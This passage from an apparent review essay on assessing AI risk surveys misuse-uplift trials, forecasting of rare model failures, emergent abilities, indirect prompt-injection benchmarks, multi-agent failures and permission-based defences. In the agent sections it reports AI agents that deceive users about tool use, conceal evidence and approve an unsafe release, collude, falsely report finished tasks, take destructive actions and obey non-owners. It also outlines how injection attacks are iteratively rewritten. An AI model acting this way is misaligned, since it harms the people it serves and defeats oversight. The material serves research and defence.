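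Tests at a computer had suggested much more. One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and better than experts. One explanation is that practical skill is the necessary condition, and a model can't supply it in text.

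Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explains only part of the result. They reexamined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices at a planning stage that needs only a computer. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so laboratory skill seemed to be the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had ended up with a workable plan, and the success rate measured against that group is 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

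Some of the 27 people with unworkable plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% may be too high. But part of what looked like a lasting human limitation was a weakness of mid-2025 software, and an inability argument that cited the trial would have needed revision within about a year. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never a dependable barrier.

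Developers continue to use such studies to justify releases. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial comparing its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small, had an outlier and produced no statistically significant result, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models can't show this by itself, because both might help equally. A small trial that finds no difference also leaves a wide range of possible effects, as the much larger laboratory trial did.

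### Bottlenecks outside the model

Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Someone planning an attack would have to obtain these without attracting attention, and would need money and somewhere to work. If one of these is necessary, it limits the risk from every model, including untested models and those not yet released.

Screening of DNA orders is an example. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with sequences known to be dangerous and check who is asking. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies that screen fill 95% of all orders and catch 99% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a company at random would get through about 6% of the time:

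0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

However, an attacker doesn't have to choose a supplier at random, and one who could find a company that doesn't screen would face no check. Passing the screen is necessary only if every supplier applies it. Extending screening to the last 5% of orders would therefore do far more against a determined buyer than raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9%. Screening also relies on a list of dangerous sequences, which may be incomplete.

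Without evidence that several such barriers are independent, an analyst can claim only the limit set by the strongest one. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers could find the money, 10% the materials and 10% a laboratory. If the three were independent, only one in 1,000 attackers could find all of them. But a wealthy, well-organized group is likely to find all three. If the same 10% of attackers could overcome every barrier, the figure would be 10%.

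AI may also weaken barriers that seem unrelated to it. A model that helps someone earn or steal money makes it more likely that they can pay for equipment, and a persuasive model might help them recruit someone who already has laboratory access. An estimate of how many people can meet a condition today may therefore be too low once people have better AI.

Cyberattackers face fewer physical bottlenecks, since a computer and a connection may be enough, so the harm usually has to be limited at the target. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands an intruder sends to the control computer. Restrictions on what an AI agent may do can work the same way if the agent can't change them. The valve's designer doesn't need to know how an intruder would get in, but does need to recognize beforehand that excess pressure is a danger.

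## Experiments on predicting rare failures and new capabilities

Nobody can wait 30 years for a test result, or test a larger model before training it. Analysts can instead extrapolate from a few thousand queries to the billions a released model will receive, or from small models to a large one. If accurate, these forecasts would let them estimate the risk of failures nobody has seen yet. Researchers have checked both kinds of forecast against actual results.

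### Forecasting the worst query

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 queries can rule out only failure rates above 0.3%, because each test gives only a pass or fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by giving each one an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. A tester who saw one refusal would record a pass, but the elicitation probability of 0.001 shows how likely the query is to get the instructions.

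Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. With 1,000 test queries, a tester can estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000) directly, but Q(100,000) depends on queries that are probably missing from the test set. Jones and colleagues found that for large n these values often follow a power law:

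−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

The tester estimates the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. The relationship is a straight line on suitable axes, and the tester extends this line to make the forecast. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern. The table illustrates such a forecast with invented figures.

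| Number of queries, n | Q(n) | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) | Measurement |
| 1,000 | 10⁻² (1%) | Measurement |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹ (10%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵ (32%) | Forecast |

In this example, each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent. A tester who took one response to each of the 1,000 queries would have about a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour, but the behaviour would almost certainly appear among 100,000 queries.

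Jones and colleagues tried the method on four of Anthropic's Claude models. They had another model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and for most experiments they calculated the probability that a query would produce a specific harmful answer. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

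The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Most of the largest misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is reassuring because underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

A model can word harmful help in many ways, so one particular sentence doesn't represent it well. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled full responses and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

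All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where attackers adapt or users find new purposes. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries a day requires a millionfold one.

### When the worst queries are of a different kind

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that testers who try a million prompts will probably find none of these, but users who send ten billion will send about 100 of them. If these prompts differ in kind from the rest, a line fitted to the test set describes only the other prompts and may forecast far too few failures.

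They found underestimates on real prompts as well. From WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they took prompts marked as toxic and calculated the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, so the models looked safer than they were. This is one dataset and a crude measure of harm, but random noise doesn't explain the errors, because with this method noise usually makes the forecast too high.

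If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare failures from common prompts alone. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the results in the simulated deployment.

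In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. However, the training set has to include examples of the rare kind, so the method can't prepare a model for an attack unlike any the developer has collected.

Small test sets can also produce patterns that disappear in larger ones. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of a model's toxicity scores, which describes how quickly extreme scores become rarer. Adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, and the fitted curves passed a standard statistical check, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The calculation used only the top 5% of scores, so the smaller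 experiment relied on 100 values for each condition. Jones and colleagues fit their line to ten values and acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

### Measuring very small probabilities

A forecaster first has to measure elicitation probabilities, which can take thousands of sampled responses per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

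Their cheaper method is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a response. If 100 of 500 responses are harmful and each has this weight, the estimate for the original model is

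100 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0002

In tests, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

The measurements also showed that testers can't treat different phrasings of a request as interchangeable. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had a less than one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One rewording with essentially the same meaning raised that chance to 19%.

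Angell and colleagues could use a test set containing 30% of their data to predict the worst result among the unseen queries. The data consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the unseen queries. Predicting the response to a new request would be harder.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs instead. They asked how often random prompts would make a very small model produce a chosen token when the true rate was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true rates, but gave each estimation method only enough computing power to run 65,536. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it has to find prompts that trigger the output, which is the same problem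 red-teamers face.

Wu and Hilton also fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it, which doesn't require finding a triggering prompt. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search methods often find no triggering prompts for the rarest outputs and estimate their probability as zero, while the main extrapolation method tends to overestimate it. An overestimate is usually better than an underestimate when assessing a possible catastrophe. Both studies used models with at most four layers and drew prompts from a distribution that the researchers had specified exactly, which nobody can do for real prompts.

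### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and one OpenAI model, removed the last response from each and had a newer model write a replacement. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. After the newer model's release, the researchers counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026.

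When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, about the same as chance. The rates predicted from the replays were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

A much simpler forecast did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their replay-based predictions before looking at the results and compared them with the assumption that every misbehaviour would remain as common as under the previous model. The replays were closer for only 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score was no better. They did better on the categories that matter most, those whose rates changed substantially, where they were closer for 8 of 11.

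The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Most of the error remained, so most of it came from differences between the replay software and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

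Replays can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has listed, because the new responses can be automatically audited for anything unfamiliar. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that their audit would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in that period's ChatGPT traffic. We can't infer much from one success about how often the audit would miss something rarer.

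A model may also recognize a conventional test and behave better than it would with a real user. Replays largely avoid this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to distinguish tests from real conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replays.

Outside researchers can try the method with public conversations. Using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest loss of accuracy for much older data. However, the comparison covered only OpenAI's models and ordinary chat.

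Replays, like other tests, can miss rare catastrophes when the sample is too small. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also leave out whatever a model's new tools make possible, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't establish reliability after such a change.

### Sudden abilities and how to score them

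Forecasts about larger language models start from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, training data and computing power together. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that particular abilities can still appear abruptly during this smooth decline. They compared the difference to weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

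One example Ganguli and colleagues gave was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The researchers warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

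*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in capability come from the researchers' choice of metric. Addition shows how this could happen. Suppose a sum has four digits, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability d. The model then gets the whole sum right with probability d⁴, so the fourth root of the share of correct sums gives its accuracy per digit.

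| Version of GPT-3 | Sums entirely correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | Under 1% | Under 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The first column of percentages looks like a sudden breakthrough, while the second rises much more steadily. Someone who scored individual digits could have extrapolated a trend while almost every complete answer was still wrong. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that the researchers found this gradual improvement when they scored addition by digits. It also reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

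A jump in the rate of complete answers still matters if harm requires a complete answer. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step with a probability of 90% will complete the whole attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, analysts may be able to anticipate such a jump by measuring success on each step. But they have to know what the steps are, and an AI system may find a different route.

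Later experiments found jumps that don't depend on a strict metric. Developers start training from random values set by a number called a seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly, although models of the same size differed only in their seed. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

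*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with ten random seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. It found that abilities also appeared abruptly at random points during training, when a model learned which parts of its input to attend to for a task. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, another team saw sharp changes in factual learning even when it measured loss, a continuous quantity. The explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues therefore accounts for some jumps but probably not all.

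An analyst can still forecast outcomes that are random in this way. If six of ten small models learn a task, and the share increases with model size, the analyst can estimate the chance that a larger model will learn it and include that probability in a risk model. But the developer of an expensive model may train it only once, and can't count on getting the typical result.

### Forecasting performance on particular tasks

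Developers would like to know before training whether a model will reach a capability threshold. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend.

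Small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, as models' loss fell, their performance improved smoothly in one study but changed direction in another. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. In another case, there seemed to be no trend because the models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared over a wider range. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers run the tests, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may reduce it.

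*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes from its review of the research that choosing metrics carefully removes some irregular results but not all. The relationship between loss and ability is much more consistent when developers keep the training data the same between models.

Forecasts of average performance can be very accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted a combined score of 0.3837 for a model on 17 tasks, and the actual score was 0.3865. The forecast averaged the predictions from a separate curve for each task. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on the 17 tasks are independent and typically ten percentage points each, the error in the average is typically 10 ÷ √17, or about 2.4 points.

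This cancellation is less helpful for analyzing severe risks. A model that is better than expected at finding software flaws and worse than expected at chemistry may match the predicted average, but its extra skill with software could still enable an attack.

Steady progress can also look sudden on a percentage scale. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted a trend to results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and found that the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a score of 1% would become 6% after one year, 25% after two, 66% after three and 92% after four. The 41-point gain in the third year would look like a breakthrough, although the odds grew at the same rate every year.

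To predict that rise, a forecaster would need to know the growth rate while scores were still close to zero. A model with a 1% success rate solves about one task on a test of 100, so a tester could easily mistake its rate for 0% or 3%. The 5.8-fold figure also comes from past results, and the growth rate may differ on tests of other abilities.

Even a good forecast based on computing power leaves a range of outcomes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ considerably in reasoning and other skills. It therefore estimates the performance that developers could attain with a given amount of computation after further training, rather than the average. This is more useful for a safety threshold, because a developer needs to know how capable the model might become if someone works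 hard to improve it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model's behaviour can also change in ways that its training data doesn't suggest. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers on a general test rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

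An analyst listing the risks of such training would include bad financial advice. Dishonesty about other subjects is a less obvious risk, and an assessment limited to the model's intended use in finance could omit it.

Researchers have begun to look for advance signs of the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before the narrow training. These activations partly predicted how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. They could help a developer decide which subjects to check, but the researchers already knew what kind of change to look for.

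Failures this common are much easier to detect than to predict. To detect them, the developer only has to ask about something other than finance. If 40.7% of answers are misaligned, ten independent questions like those in the general test have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer.

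## Experiments on tool-using agents and groups of agents

A chatbot's answer has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent sends the email or makes the payment itself, and each action can change what it does next. If an agent has 20 tools and takes ten steps, the number of possible sequences of tools is

20¹⁰ ≈ 1.02 × 10¹³

or about 10 trillion. Each extra step multiplies the number by 20. The calculation also ignores what the agent does with each tool, although a payment tool might accept any amount and any account. Groups of agents add further combinations. Among 1,000 agents there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

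The number of possible tool sequences grows quickly even in simple test environments. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used security test for agents, offer about 20 tools on average and take three or four steps. With 20 tools, three steps allow 8,000 sequences. *AgentDyn*'s own tasks average 33 tools and seven steps, which allow about 43 billion sequences.

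Most of these sequences, such as checking a calendar ten times, are harmless. As with prompts, the number of sequences matters only if they are hard to sort into kinds that carry similar risks. Experiments on agents give some idea of how many kinds there are.

### Two harmless permissions

Suppose a firm lets one AI agent read customer records to answer staff questions, but doesn't let it send anything outside the firm. A second agent can email customers but can't read the records. An analyst examining each permission separately would reasonably approve both. If the firm later gives both permissions to one agent, or lets the two agents exchange messages, customer records can leave the firm in an email even though every tool works as designed.

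Small mistakes can also build up over a task. *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists compounding errors among the reasons an agent might take serious actions outside its intended scope. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it will make at least one mistake in about 10% of ten-step tasks, and later steps may rely on the mistaken result.

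### Instructions hidden in data

In the invoice fraud described earlier, an agent paid a criminal because of an instruction hidden in an invoice. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it places instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. It can work because a language model receives its user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, and can't reliably separate the user's instructions from the attacker's.

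*AgentDojo* has 97 tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 test cases in which the agent encounters a hidden instruction while working. Several defences stopped almost all of these attacks. But the hidden instructions were always the same, so a defence could do well by recognizing their wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly, based only on which earlier versions had worked. One filter had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

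In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) turned existing tests of agents' usefulness into security tests. They started from 50 tasks in each of three simulated environments (everyday apps, customer service and command-line work) and produced 183 attacks, allowing up to 12 rounds of rewriting for each. Against an undefended agent running a DeepSeek model, 50% of the attacks succeeded in the everyday apps, 46% in customer service and 44% on the command line. In the everyday apps, more than 20% of attacks succeeded even against the most resistant models tested, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

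These figures cover cases where an attacker has already placed an instruction where the agent will read it. The attacker may know the design of the agent and its defences, and an attack counts as successful once the agent requests the harmful action, even if the action then fails. A risk model would also need an estimate of how often agents encounter such attacks in ordinary use.

People are good at finding these attacks too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the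 agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real attackers would usually find it harder to succeed.

Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, whereas discoveries in the fuzzing trial slowed as testing continued. But a participant who reused an old trick in a new scenario added to the total, so the steady rate doesn't show that new kinds of attack kept appearing. The competition has been repeated, and Reflection lists rounds as recent as August 2026. If the organizers classified attacks the same way in each round, they could see whether unfamiliar kinds were becoming rarer.

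### When agents deal with one another

Hidden instructions require an attacker, but groups of agents can cause harm without one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three types of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together, as when two delivery robots block the same doorway. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or the people they act for. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, for instance by keeping prices high. The paper also identifies seven risk factors, including unequal information, network effects and selection pressures.

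These types are so broad that they cover many scenarios. An analyst who knows that collusion is possible still needs experiments to find out which agents will collude, how often, and how much harm it will do.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents acting for customers search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use it to measure how much the market benefits people and how easily someone can manipulate the agents.

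*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on markets, legal work, software releases and other tasks. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6. Most runs involved two to five agents, each acting for a different person or organization. The agents had their own documents and tools and could communicate only by message.

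In a simulated car market, no model colluded unless its instructions encouraged it to. When the instructions did encourage collusion, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. Collusion depended more on the model than on the details of the market, so a risk analyst may learn more by testing each model with such instructions than by listing every market it could enter.

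A software release went wrong in a way that tests of the individual agents could have missed. The security agent rightly blocked the release because it couldn't confirm that a malicious package was absent, but nothing in the system made its decision binding. The agent responsible for the release had private instructions to cover up the problem. It withheld the file that would have settled the question, then approved the release.

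No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so one agent's mistake could become the whole group's belief. In one test, an agent with web access wrongly reported that it had none, and the group could conclude from such a report that no agent had access. Checks built into the system worked better. An automatic comparison rejected a faulty file until the agent responsible had fixed it, and a sealed-bid auction awarded the item to the highest authorized bid, so deceptive buyers gained nothing.

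Some failures didn't affect the final result, so a test that examined only the result would not have detected them. Two agents settled a contract dispute for $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the agreement, although the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information during the negotiation.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) used a less controlled setting. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory, file storage and the ability to run commands. Some researchers acted as ordinary users and others tried to cause trouble. Across the eleven cases the study describes, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and passed unsafe practices to one another. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

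The study was exploratory and its cases are illustrations, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Laboratory experiments may also miss failures that occur elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that failures among multiple agents often appear unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

### Do new kinds of failure keep appearing?

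In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that agents' failures are easier to classify than to count. They studied seven systems, with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%, in which several agents worked together on tasks such as programming. From 150 traces (records of everything the agents wrote and did), they identified 14 kinds of failure, including repeating steps, ignoring another agent's input, stopping too early and not checking the result. They stopped adding kinds when further traces revealed nothing new, and the list also fitted two systems they had not used to create it.

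Each trace was one of an enormous number of possible sequences, yet 14 categories were enough to classify the failures found. But the sample was too small to reveal much about rare failures. By the rule of three, even if 150 more traces showed nothing new, up to 2% of traces could still contain a kind of failure missing from the list. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

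They later applied it to 1,642 traces, using a language model to assign the labels. The results show how common each kind is, but they are weak evidence that there are only 14, because a labeler who has to choose from a fixed list will usually find something that fits.

Some later studies have the same limitation. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used the 14 kinds unchanged, and *LumiMAS* (2025) matched prompt injection, corrupted memory and invented facts to kinds already on the list. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures in detail. Two fitted the list well, but the third, in which agents compromised between their estimates, had no exact match.

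Shekkizhar and colleagues provide a better test because they built a new list from their own traces before comparing it with the old one. They found 20 kinds of failure, seven of which had no equivalent among the 14 on the old list. The seven included collusion and declaring a document unavailable when another agent had it. Three of the original kinds were absent from the new list because they required agents to share a conversation or process.

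Later researchers had to add some kinds of failure, but not many. The combined lists contain about 21 kinds instead of 14, whereas adding one step to a ten-step task multiplies the number of sequences by 20. The new kinds came mainly from a change in setting, since agents that all work for one organization have little reason to hide documents or fix prices. An analyst can reasonably expect a list to cover most failures in a familiar setting, but should expect gaps when agents begin to work for competing owners.

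New abilities can have the same effect. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that *AgentDojo* tests attacks within a single task. If an agent has lasting memory, an attacker's instruction can stay there and affect later sessions. OWASP, a software security organization, lists this as a separate risk.

The length of such a list also depends on how finely the researchers divide it. Dziemian and colleagues first sorted the competition attacks into nearly 1,000 groups, then used a language model and their own judgment to reduce these to 27 strategies, though they could have stopped at 100. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, which is stronger evidence of a common weakness than the grouping is. A defence that blocked this template would prevent many attacks.

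A short list is less useful to a risk analyst if its categories mix very different consequences. One of Cemri and colleagues' 14 kinds of failure is disobeying the task specification, which could mean using the wrong format or paying the wrong person. Kaplan and Garrick's "pipe break" works as a row in a risk table because the breaks it covers do similar damage. The 14 kinds also don't correspond one-to-one with causes, since *LumiMAS* matches prompt injection to at least five of them. Cemri and colleagues made it much easier to describe how groups of agents fail, but an analyst would have to subdivide their categories to estimate the risk.

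### Rules that cover every sequence

Designers can also restrict what an agent can do, without predicting how it might fail. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker might control, and a way to communicate with the outside world. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs the agent to read the instruction, reach the data and send it out. If the designer removes any one of the three, the theft can't happen in any of the 10 trillion sequences. This applies the earlier argument from necessary conditions to permissions instead of a model's abilities.

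The rule is also easy to check. An engineer labels each of the 20 tools by which of the three abilities it provides, then sees whether the agent has all three. The amount of work doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extends the idea beyond stolen data. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision or another reliable check. The invoice-paying agent has all three, because it reads invoices from outside, has access to the firm's bank account and can send money. To follow the rule, the firm could have a clerk approve each payment.

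These rules can fail if engineers apply them to each agent separately. Suppose one agent reads incoming emails and customer records but can't send anything outside the firm. It passes summaries to another agent, which sends emails. Each agent seems to lack at least one of the three abilities, but together they have all three. To prevent this, engineers have to label the summaries as both private and untrustworthy, and treat any agent that receives them as handling private and untrustworthy data. A computer could trace these labels through a network of 1,000 agents without listing the possible sequences, if it had a record of every connection.

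Memory creates a similar gap between sessions. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and save an instruction hidden in it. On Tuesday it opens the customer records and can send email, but reads nothing new from outside. Each session would appear to comply with Meta's rule unless the engineers also treated the agent's memory as an untrustworthy input.

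### What enforcement costs

CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses software to enforce restrictions on data. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into a short program. For a request to pay a bill, the program might read the file and then send the money, and text hidden in the bill can't add another step. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every use of a tool against the owner's policies.

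*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that this approach protects better against unfamiliar attacks than methods that look for suspicious text, because it depends on where the data came from. The paper adds that CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of that language make it hard to guarantee where information will go.

An agent that ignores all outside instructions is less useful when it can't plan the whole task in advance. For example, a shop's website may ask a customer to log in before paying, and such an agent will never complete the purchase. Only six of the 97 tasks in *AgentDojo* require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, so CaMeL could protect the agent and still let it complete many tasks. Li and colleagues designed 60 tasks that all require such changes, and an agent using CaMeL completed none.

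The table compares CaMeL with two less restrictive defences. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can recognize it. DRIFT makes a plan in advance, like CaMeL, but can approve some changes to it later. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and fixed attacks, while Wang and colleagues used a DeepSeek model and adaptive attacks, so the results are comparable only within each test. The figures from Wang and colleagues are for everyday apps.

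| Defence | Li: usefulness without attacks | Li: attacks that succeeded | Wang: usefulness without attacks | Wang: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 80.4% | 25.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 22.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 33.7% | 0% |

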